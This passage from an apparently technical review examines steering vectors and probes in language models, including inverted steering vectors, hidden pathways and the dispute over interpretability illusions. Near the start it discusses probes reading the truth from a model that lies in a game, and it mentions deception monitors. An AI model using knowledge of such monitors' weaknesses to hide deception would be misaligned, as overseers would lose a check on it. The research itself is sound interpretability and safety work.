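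Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one on the prompt under test and the other on a different version of it. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The ally trials therefore do little to determine how a probe will perform on rival trials.

This game is also relevant to the answer-basin hypothesis. The lying model preferred the false answer on every rival trial, yet a probe could still read the true bit from its activations, so they contained more than the model's preference between answers. However, the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu also didn't test whether the model used this information.

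*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) provides some evidence from ordinary true and false claims. It compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no judgments in 15 open models. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, it found that two models both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time when judged by their outputs and 9.1% when judged by probes. The improvement came from higher accuracy, so the probes weren't simply reading the answer the model would have given. They could still have been reading a more reliable measure of the same preference.

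### Agreement among the individual differences

When contrast examples come in pairs, an experimenter can check whether all the pairs differ in the same way. Let d_i be the difference between the two activations in pair i. The steering vector v is the average of these differences, and the *directional agreement* of the differences is the average, over all pairs, of the cosine between d_i and v.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared steering vectors built from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer itself. It used 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's behaviour and personality, and tested only Llama 2 7B Chat. Vectors from the same dataset but different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, although no type clearly steered better than the others. Steering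 made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which extends this work, compared the vectors' effects in more detail. The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer regardless of prompt type. On individual questions, the correlations between prompt types were much more mixed and sometimes negative, so vectors with similar average effects were not interchangeable.

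Steering tended to have larger effects and backfire on fewer questions in datasets with higher directional agreement. This agreement can be estimated from the lengths of the vectors. Because v is the average of the d_i, its length is the average of ‖d_i‖ cos(d_i, v). If the individual differences are about equally long, the average cosine is roughly the length of v divided by the length of a typical difference. In the most steerable datasets, individual differences were about twice as long as v, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, which implies an average cosine below 0.25.

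It makes sense that agreement predicts reliability, because steering adds the same vector on every prompt, which should work better when every prompt needs a similar change. Braun notes that the evidence is only a correlation, and that a coherent linear representation of the behaviour in the model might cause both agreement and reliability.

But agreement can't reveal a confound that all the pairs share. If every pair differs by (1, 3), where the first number is correctness and the second is confidence, agreement is 1 even though v is mostly confidence. If half of the pairs differ by (1, 3) and half by (1, −3), the confidence differences cancel and v is (1, 0), which is pure correctness, but agreement falls to 0.32.

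Braun's results suggest that shared confounds can raise agreement. Prompts with instructions or worked examples produced higher agreement than prompts with only the answer added, but they didn't steer more reliably. Within each dataset, all the positive prompts used one instruction and all the negative prompts used another, so every difference included the difference between the two instructions. That shared difference may have raised agreement without improving the vector. Braun acknowledges another possible explanation, that the test format favoured vectors from the answer-only prompts.

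To remove a shared confound, an experimenter needs examples in which the confound and the concept don't vary together, such as the conflict questions or the rival trials. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) suggests a way to look for possible confounds. The experimenter lists the concepts that might differ between the two sets, computes a separate direction for each, measures how much of the original difference lies along each direction, and steers with each one alone. This method can find only the confounds the experimenter lists, though collecting examples from many different settings may stop some of the others from varying with the concept.

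## Directions that detect a concept and directions that change it

Even with perfectly balanced contrast examples, "the direction for politeness" can refer to two different vectors. One is the set of weights that best predicts politeness from an activation, which a probe learns. The other is the change in the activation when politeness changes, which the difference of means estimates. The two point the same way only in special cases, and neither has to match the direction that the model's later layers respond to.

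### The best probe in the linear case

Suppose that the activations with a concept and those without it form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. Let δ be the difference between their averages. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much the coordinates vary, separately and together, among activations of the same class. A linear probe with weights w gives an activation the score wᵀh. The two classes' average scores differ by wᵀδ, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. The best weights make the gap large relative to the spread, so they maximise

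(wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw = cδ for some number c. Rescaling w doesn't change the ratio, so we can take c = 1:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

This points along δ if, for example, the coordinates are uncorrelated and all vary equally. Otherwise it usually doesn't. Take δ = (1, 0), and suppose that both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then

w = (1, −0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ (2.78, −2.22)

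The cosine between w and δ is 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees.

The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, yet the probe gives it almost as much weight as the first because the two coordinates share noise. When the second is 1 above its average, the first tends to be 0.8 above its own, whether or not the concept is present, and the probe subtracts this excess. When the classes are equally common, classifying with w instead of the first coordinate alone raises accuracy from 69% to 80%.

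The vector w detects the concept better than δ, but it isn't necessarily a better steering vector. Suppose that the later layers compute h₁ + 2h₂ and that a higher result makes the reply politer. Adding δ raises the result by 1, but adding w changes it by 2.78 − 4.44, or about −1.67, which makes the reply ruder. If the later layers computed wᵀh instead, adding w would raise the result more than adding any other vector of the same length. Neither δ nor Σ contains any information about what the later layers compute.

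### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the weights that extract a signal a *filter* and how the signal appears in the recordings a *pattern*. In their simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second channel from the first leaves only the signal. The pattern is (1, 0), since the signal appears only in the first channel.

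They also show how to recover the pattern from the filter. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data. In the politeness example, this formula converts the filter (2.78, −2.22) into a multiple of the pattern (1, 0). The recovered pattern depends on the filter, so if a probe has learned a confound along with the concept, the pattern includes the confound too.

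The better vector depends on the purpose. In neuroscience, a brain–computer interface requires an accurate filter, while a surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the signal arises. A deception monitor also requires an accurate filter, but describing how activations change when a model deceives requires the pattern.

Haufe and colleagues report that filters often differ considerably between datasets recorded from one person in one session, while patterns stay relatively stable. A filter depends on the noise as well as the signal, so two probes with low cosine similarity may be detecting the same change against different noise. Multiplying each probe's weights by the covariance of its own data before comparing them would help rule this out.

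A pattern is a natural candidate for a steering vector, but it may not work as one because it only describes how recordings vary with a signal.

### Three directions for one outcome

In language models, the angle between w and δ can be much larger than 39 degrees. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (*How Language Models Choose Sides*, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt asking for JSON and a user asking for plain prose. They then tried to predict which instruction the model would follow, using the activation at the last prompt token.

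| Direction | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, δ | 0.81 |
| Σ⁻¹δ | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 |

A classifier using only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 0.80, so the difference of means added almost nothing to these features. The average absolute cosine across layers was 0.02 between δ and Σ⁻¹δ, 0.07 between δ and the logistic regression weights, and 0.30 between the two probes. A cosine of 0.02 between δ and Σ⁻¹δ is possible only if the activations' variance in some direction is at least several thousand times their variance in another. When variance is this uneven, a probe's weights can depend mostly on cancelling noise.

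The researchers steered the model on four of the conflicts and excluded replies that were broken text. Without steering, the model obeyed the system prompt 13.2% of the time. Adding Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that best separated the outcomes, raised this to only 15.6%. The average of four logistic regression probes, one for each conflict, worked best and reached 53.0%. At a somewhat lower strength, the average reached 39.5%, while the individual probes ranged from 11% to 26%. Averaging may have helped by diluting the noise-cancelling weights specific to each conflict, but the researchers did not test this.

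Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not report steering with δ. Their results are good evidence that the most accurate detector can be a poor steering vector, but they don't show that a difference of means would have steered better.

### Reading and intervening at the final layer

At the final layer, the relation between reading and changing a concept follows from how the model chooses words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept through counterfactual pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. The model has a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary and compares it with the final activation, which they write as λ. The log-odds between two words are

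log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the differences between the vectors for "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man", and other such pairs all point in the same direction, that direction can be used to read gender from the activation. Unlike a probe's weights, it isn't affected by correlations in the texts, such as French passages being more often about men.

To change gender alone, an experimenter needs a vector that raises these log-odds without affecting any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language. Suppose the reading direction is (1, 0) for gender, where higher values mean feminine, and (1, 1) for language, where higher values mean French. Adding (1, 0) raises both sets of log-odds by 1, so the next word is more likely to be feminine and also more likely to be French. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds for gender by 1 and leaves those for language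 unchanged. The intervening direction for gender therefore depends on the reading directions of other concepts.

Park and colleagues connect the two directions with a "causal inner product". An inner product multiplies two vectors, here as aᵀMb for some matrix M, and determines which vectors count as perpendicular. They choose M so that the reading directions of independently variable concepts are perpendicular, and prove that multiplying a reading direction by M then gives the intervening direction. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) meets this condition and turns (1, 0) into (1, −1).

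They estimate M as the inverse covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary, and use it to turn reading weights into a change. The formula for the best probe is similar, but it uses the inverse covariance of activations to turn a change into reading weights.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- There are as many independently variable concepts as the activation has dimensions, and their reading directions span the whole space.
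- For a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, such concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that the word is French, for instance, gives little information about whether it refers to a woman.
- The word that the model writes settles the value of the concept.
- One number per dimension remains free, and the researchers set them all to 1 for lack of a principle that would fix them.

The last choice is only partly arbitrary. In the two-number example, every M that makes (1, 0) and (1, 1) perpendicular gives an intervening direction along (1, −1), so the choice of M changes only its length.

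Without such a principle, even the angle between two concepts is undetermined, because changing the coordinates of activations and word vectors together can make perpendicular reading directions nearly parallel without altering any output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

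Tests on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters supported the account. For 26 of 27 concepts, word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. Adding the intervening direction for gender after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". Across similar contexts, it made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without favouring the capitalised "King". The evidence from perpendicularity is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the pattern turns up practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. If so, finding two concepts perpendicular does little to confirm the theory. The objection doesn't apply to the intervention results.

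The theory also covers only the final activation. Most steering changes activations in earlier layers, where no fixed set of word vectors determines how the model reads a concept.

### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

A vector can separate activations almost perfectly and still shift behaviour in the wrong direction. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such cases in the outputs of single attention heads, before the model adds those outputs to the residual stream. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: refusal, truthfulness, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards) and corrigibility (accepting correction).

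For each concept, the researchers computed a difference of means for every attention head and kept the heads that separated the two classes well, mostly with an AUROC of at least 0.85. They then steered each head separately at more than 40 strengths and measured the model's preference between two answers. In one Qwen head, the wealth-seeking vector had an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour the wealth-seeking answer less. The average effect is reversed here, unlike in cases where steering backfires only on some prompts.

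The researchers picked three inverted and three regular vectors for every combination of model and concept, so the equal totals in the main analysis, 45 of each, don't show how common inversion is. A count for Gemma better indicates this. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the effect is the gap between the best score on one side of zero steering strength and the worst score on the other.

| Where the vector acts | Candidates | Inverted, effect ≥ 0.1 | Inverted, effect ≥ 0.3 | Regular, effect ≥ 0.1 | Regular, effect ≥ 0.3 |
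|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 | 42 | 95 | 52 |
| Layer outputs | 91 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 9 |

Among attention heads, strong inverted vectors were nearly as common as strong regular ones. At layer outputs, where experimenters usually add steering vectors, inversion was rare and weak. Inversion is therefore a serious concern for methods that steer individual heads, but a much smaller one for the usual method of steering layer outputs.

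Other heads' activations can reveal the inversion before the model writes anything. Torop and colleagues steered one head and measured how far the outputs of later heads moved along their own vectors for the same concept. Regular vectors usually moved them towards the concept and inverted vectors away from it. The average movement distinguished regular from inverted vectors with an AUROC of 0.91. The researchers then used this average to correct inference-time intervention, a method that steers many of the best-detecting heads at once. Reversing the vectors that moved later heads the wrong way improved written replies in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

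The paper offers this measure as a diagnostic and doesn't explain why inversion happens. It may happen because some heads counteract what is already in the residual stream. Such a head would respond more strongly when wealth-seeking is present, so its output would help detect the concept, but amplifying that output would suppress it. The head could still represent the concept, since its output would carry information about wealth-seeking that later layers use to reduce it. A vector may therefore represent a concept even if it fails to promote it.

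### Why a good detector may have little effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a steering vector into three factors. They choose a set of tokens that express a concept and let r be a list with a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other token. For a small push v at an activation with Jacobian J, the change in the tokens' total probability is approximately

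σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where σ is the standard deviation and corr the correlation over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. The first factor, *capacity*, measures how strongly the push affects the output at all. *Responsiveness*, the second, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the tokens' current total probability, so it is 0.5 when P is 50% and only about 0.1 when P is 1%. The third, *alignment*, measures whether the push favours the right tokens, and a negative value means that it suppresses the concept.

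For example, suppose that P is 10% and the push raises the logits of the concept's tokens by 0.1 and leaves all other logits unchanged. Capacity is then 0.03, responsiveness 0.3 and alignment 1, so the predicted rise in P is 0.9 percentage points, compared with an exact rise of 0.94.

The researchers measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At equal length, differences of means had 26% more capacity than the weights of linear probes and 90% more than random directions. This fits the linear case, where much of a probe's length may serve to cancel noise. Alignment varied between contexts, so the same vector could promote a concept in one text and suppress it in another.

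They also trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions. These steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model, and were only 3% worse at detecting the concept. Many different probes must therefore detect a concept almost equally well, so a probe's high accuracy is little evidence that it is the direction the model uses.

### Predicting steering with the logit lens

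Whether a concept can already be decoded with the model's output step at a given layer should help predict how steering at that layer affects the output. Billa (2026) tested this with the logit lens in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. For each layer, he measured *linear accessibility*, the share of prompts on which the lens ranks the correct next token first. He then steered with a difference-of-means vector and recorded the largest rise in the probability of a chosen answer.

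The main test used 24 families of questions with two possible one-token answers, such as whether a place is in Europe or Asia. Peak accessibility predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Part of this correlation comes from families where both measures were close to zero. The last column leaves out families with a peak accessibility of 10% or less.

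| Model | Nearly all families | Accessibility above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9 families) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12 families) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10 families) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13 families) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14 families) |

The measure therefore reliably identifies concepts that won't respond to steering, and in three of the models it also ranked the other concepts well. In one exception, accessibility in Gemma was 27% for whether a number is odd or even, but steering barely changed the answer. When Billa passed that steering vector through the output step, more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above the target token.

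The accuracy of trained probes was much less predictive of whether steering would work. On five other kinds of question, the probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma, even though steering at the early layers had no effect. Some of that accuracy may be due to imbalanced data. In one set, only 10 of 433 prompts had the target answer, so if the probe's task was to identify those, always answering "no" would have been right 98% of the time.

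### A representation or a push on output words

Linear accessibility and steering success both depend on the same output words, so the correlation between them doesn't show that the model represents a concept with the steering vector. A vector added late in the residual stream stays in the final sum and affects the logits directly, whatever the remaining layers compute. A vector close to the output vector for "Paris" would make "Paris" more likely after almost any prompt, even in a model that never used that vector to represent the city.

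Billa steered Gemma from London towards Paris at layer 22 of 26, and the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". When he did the same in OLMo-2-1B, the model put the British government in Paris and then mentioned the French government. The steering may have changed the model's internal record of the location, or it may have made the model output the word "Paris", and the model then kept the rest of its text consistent with that word.

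An experimenter could separate these explanations by adding the vector's direct contribution to the logits while leaving the residual stream unchanged. If the replies were the same as under steering, the vector would be working by directly changing the probabilities of output words. Yuan and Vlachos's logit control was a simple version of this test, and its results matched steering. The experimenter could also ask a question whose answer the vector doesn't directly promote. For example, a model that used the changed location should name the Seine when asked which river runs through the city.

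Low accessibility is weak evidence that a representation is missing. In Gemma, the logit lens found no correct answers in the first 16 layers for any of the five kinds of question, but a small trained network recovered 91% of the answers to sequence questions, such as which day follows Wednesday, at layer 5. A concept that the model uses only in intermediate steps may never align with an output word. Accessibility isn't always necessary even for control, as the function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* showed.

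In *Steering the Language Axis*, the direction that detects the output language also changes it, although the best layer for steering varies with the model, the language pair and even which of the two languages the model is switching to. Making particular words more likely seems a less complete explanation here. A vector could raise the probability of thousands of French words, but this wouldn't determine which of them belongs next. If the French reply still answers the question, the later layers must have combined the vector's effect with the content of the prompt.

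## Steering into activations the model does not produce on its own

Later layers may process a steering vector's effect using parts of the network that ordinary text never activates. The intervention then produces the predicted behaviour but provides little evidence about how the model normally produces it. Grant and colleagues call these parts *hidden pathways*, which are units, directions or circuits that are inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but become active and affect the output under an intervention.

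### A steering vector that works through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit that sorts activations into two classes, A and B. It takes an activation of four numbers and computes three units, each of which outputs 0 when its weighted sum is negative (a rule known as ReLU):

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

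The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. A positive score means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. Each class has two natural activations, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B. The difference of means is therefore v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
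| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding v moves both B activations into class A. In case 2, this happens through u₁, which also detects one of the natural A activations. But in case 1, it happens only through u₃, which is 0 on all four natural activations.

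The cause is h₄, which is 0 in one B case and 1 in the other. Its average is 0.5, so v subtracts 0.5 from it in both cases. In case 1 this takes h₄ to −0.5, a value that no natural activation has, and u₃ switches on. If h₄ were set back to 0, the score would return to 0. An experimenter who looked only at the predicted class would count both cases as equally successful.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations and checking whether the effect persists. In case 1 it doesn't, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural activation was responsible. However, both steered activations move to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the score is 0, so the flip also disappears in case 2, which used a normal unit. That point is the average of the two A activations, yet the circuit doesn't classify it as A, so an average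 of natural activations need not behave like a natural activation. Grant and colleagues also recommend recording which units are active, which distinguishes the two cases better.

The circuit shows that a difference of means can work in this way, but not how often it does in language models.

### When an unnatural activation is harmless

An experiment that produces an unnatural activation can still support a sound conclusion. A change in the behavioural null space is harmless because, by definition, it doesn't affect the output. Grant and colleagues describe another harmless case, in which the later computation depends only on the sign of some component. Suppose this is true of the second component, h₂, and that natural activations are either (1, 1) or (5, 3). Replacing h₂ in the second activation with its value from the first gives (5, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output doesn't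 change because h₂ is still positive.

The harm from steering into unnatural activations depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. A change that alters an intermediate layer but not the final output undermines claims about that layer, though not claims about the whole computation. An experimenter may also push an activation off the natural distribution on purpose, to confirm that a direction thought to be inert has no effect.

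Some changes look harmless only because the experimenter has tested too few contexts. Grant and colleagues call these *dormant behavioural changes*. They extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number c that depends on the context. The class with the highest score wins, and A wins ties:

- A scores u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B scores 0.25
- C scores u₃ + c − 1

On natural activations u₃ is 0, so class C is chosen only if c exceeds 1.25. (The paper gives this threshold as 1, but C's score only becomes positive there.) In steered case 1, u₃ is 0.5, so A scores 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The result is class A when c is at most 0.75 and class C when c is higher. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, steering therefore produces a class that no natural activation would receive. If c were below 0.75 in all the test contexts, the vector would appear to work perfectly.

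### Joining an inert direction to a dormant one

Researchers had already disagreed about a related problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined activation patching, which runs a model on one prompt but replaces an activation with its value from another. In the version they studied, the experimenter replaces only the component along a direction v of length 1. Patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

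h′ = h_B + (vᵀh_A − vᵀh_B)v

If the model then answers as it would on prompt A, it is tempting to conclude that v carries the difference between the prompts. Makelov and colleagues show how to build a v that passes this test without doing so. Let W be the matrix that reads the activation, and take two perpendicular directions of length 1:

- n is inert. It differs between the prompts, by D = nᵀh_A − nᵀh_B, but Wn = 0, so later layers can't detect it.
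- m is dormant. It would change the output if it varied, but it has the same value on both prompts.

Now let v = (n + m)/√2. The component along v differs between the prompts by D/√2, all of it due to n. After the patch, the next step of the model receives

Wh′ = Wh_B + (D/2)Wm

Patching along n alone would do nothing because W's output doesn't depend on it, and patching along m alone would do nothing because both activations already have the same value along m. Patching along their combination changes the activation along m by an amount set by the difference along n.

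In a toy network, an input x produces the activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Here h₁ is inert because it doesn't affect the output, h₂ is dormant because it would affect the output but is always 0, and h₃ carries the signal. Patching the activation for x = 1 with the one for x = 5 along h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. Neither activation occurs naturally, since h₁ always equals h₃ in this network. That mismatch is the only unnatural feature of the first activation, and it has no effect on the output because h₁ is inert. The second patch produces an output of 5 by making h₂ nonzero, which no input does.

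A dormant direction is enough for steering, because the experimenter chooses α instead of taking the size of the change from another prompt. The inert part only makes the vector look more like a representation, by letting an observer read the concept along it. The artificial politeness vector (1, 1) in the first section has the same structure.

### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this construction in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeat one name as the giver, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct completion is the name that appears once, here Mary. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads signal which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

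The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. They trained one direction inside the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in logits. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone, and a larger reduction means it has reversed on average.

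| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

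The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its inert part is removed, while the residual-stream direction stays mostly effective after the same change. Replacing the whole MLP activation, including the trained direction, slightly strengthens the model's preference for the correct name. So the MLP direction has an effect only when the rest of the activation is unchanged.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so a faithful direction will often have an inert part too. This is right, which means an inert part alone is not a reason to doubt a direction.

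They also argue that the test of removing the inert part rejects good directions. In the toy network, they split the faithful direction (0, 0, 1) into an inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder kept only 20% of the effect. But the remainder has a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the patch keeps the whole effect. (Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger.)

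The test does have a different weakness in the toy network, where both the faithful direction and the misleading one, (1, 1, 0)/√2, pass. The network's output responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1), so the remainder of every direction that affects the output lies along that line. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. The MLP patch switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure, and they point out that a 50% reduction in preference can mean a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the change in this experiment was larger. The average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name, and a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a reduction matters because several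 components often contribute to one answer.

Their second experiment is weaker because they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. The directions changed the city in which GPT-2 XL placed a landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the effect again disappeared without the inert part. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair may only make the model return one particular answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, which tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

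Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got similar results, with about 4% of answers switching for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. Both sides therefore doubt that the MLP represents the position of the name, but they disagree about whether the method would mislead someone who used it properly.

The MLP could still contain two real signals that normally cancel. Grant and colleagues give an example with the output h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄, where h₁ and h₂ are always equal in normal operation. Patching h₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes the output from 1 to −1. The output depends on h₂, but h₁ cancels its effect unless h₂ is patched separately. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely in GPT-2 because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A random MLP can't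 have learned to represent name positions, so this is good evidence that a successful patch inside an MLP doesn't require a learned representation there.

They advise working in the residual stream, because every earlier contribution at a token position passes through it. Most steering vectors already act there. In GPT-2 Small, they found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component, which is also evidence against the shared null space that Venkatesh and Kurapath assume. But steering the residual stream can switch on a silent unit in a later layer, as in the ReLU circuit.

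### How far interventions move activations

Intervening on activations can easily move them outside the natural distribution. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinate axes contains every point made by combining its points' coordinates in this way.

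They also measured how far three real methods move activations in Llama models: adding a difference of means, passing activations through a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must travel to match another set. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, since the distance includes harmless departures.

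In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally. Their prompts contained ten examples of a task, such as English words with Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In shuffled prompts, the examples had the wrong answers. They steered the model on these shuffled prompts with function vectors, which they built from the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts.

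The reference effect is the effect of replacing the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. Steering achieved 54% of this effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the vectors were respectively 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the shuffled and correct activations at the chosen layer. Vectors of that typical length had almost no effect, and replacing the activation at that layer alone gave less than 2% of the reference effect.

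These vectors don't recreate the model's natural activation at the layer where they act, but they might still lead to a natural activation in a later layer. The researchers steered at layers 7 and 8, where the last token may not yet have collected much information about the task from the examples. If the model normally collects that information in later layers, a transplant at one early layer would fail even if steering eventually produced a natural activation. The researchers also chose settings where steering worked well, and tested one task per model.

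However, natural-sized edits can work. The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. They then altered the activation at a written state without changing the text, using differences between average activations within a 16-dimensional subspace. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after edits in random subspaces. When they changed the move, the result changed to match. This is much better evidence of a representation than a changed answer alone, because the model used the new value in a further calculation.

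A function vector also worked in this model, producing the intended next state in 64% of held-out cases in the first version. But its cosine similarity with the matching edit was only about 0.25, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Someone who saw only the model's answers would take the two interventions for the same change.

### A partial remedy

Grant and colleagues try to keep altered activations close to natural ones by adding a penalty to distributed alignment search. Let h′ be the patched activation and h* the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. The penalty is

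½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½cos(h′, h*)

In a Llama model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without making the patches less accurate. In small synthetic networks, a version of the penalty restricted to the directions found by the search reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Directions trained with this version on one group of classes also worked better on another group, which is some evidence that staying close to natural activations helps an intervention generalise.

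The penalty has no effect on an ordinary difference of means, because computing one involves no training. The penalty also requires knowing which natural activations have the intended values, and it reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to tell which departures are harmful.

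Using an average as the target can also fail. In the paper's own ReLU circuit, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit classifies as B.

### Steering along a curve

Averages are especially misleading when natural activations lie on a curve. Suppose a concept has four values, whose activations lie on a circle at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The average of the first two is (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle. The step from the first value to the second is (−1, 1), and the step from the third to the fourth is (1, −1). A vector that advances the concept in one place therefore reverses it in another, so no single direction can represent the concept everywhere.

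Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a curve of this kind in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve. Steering halfway along the straight line between the activations for 300 and 700 moved the predicted mean towards 500, but also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100.

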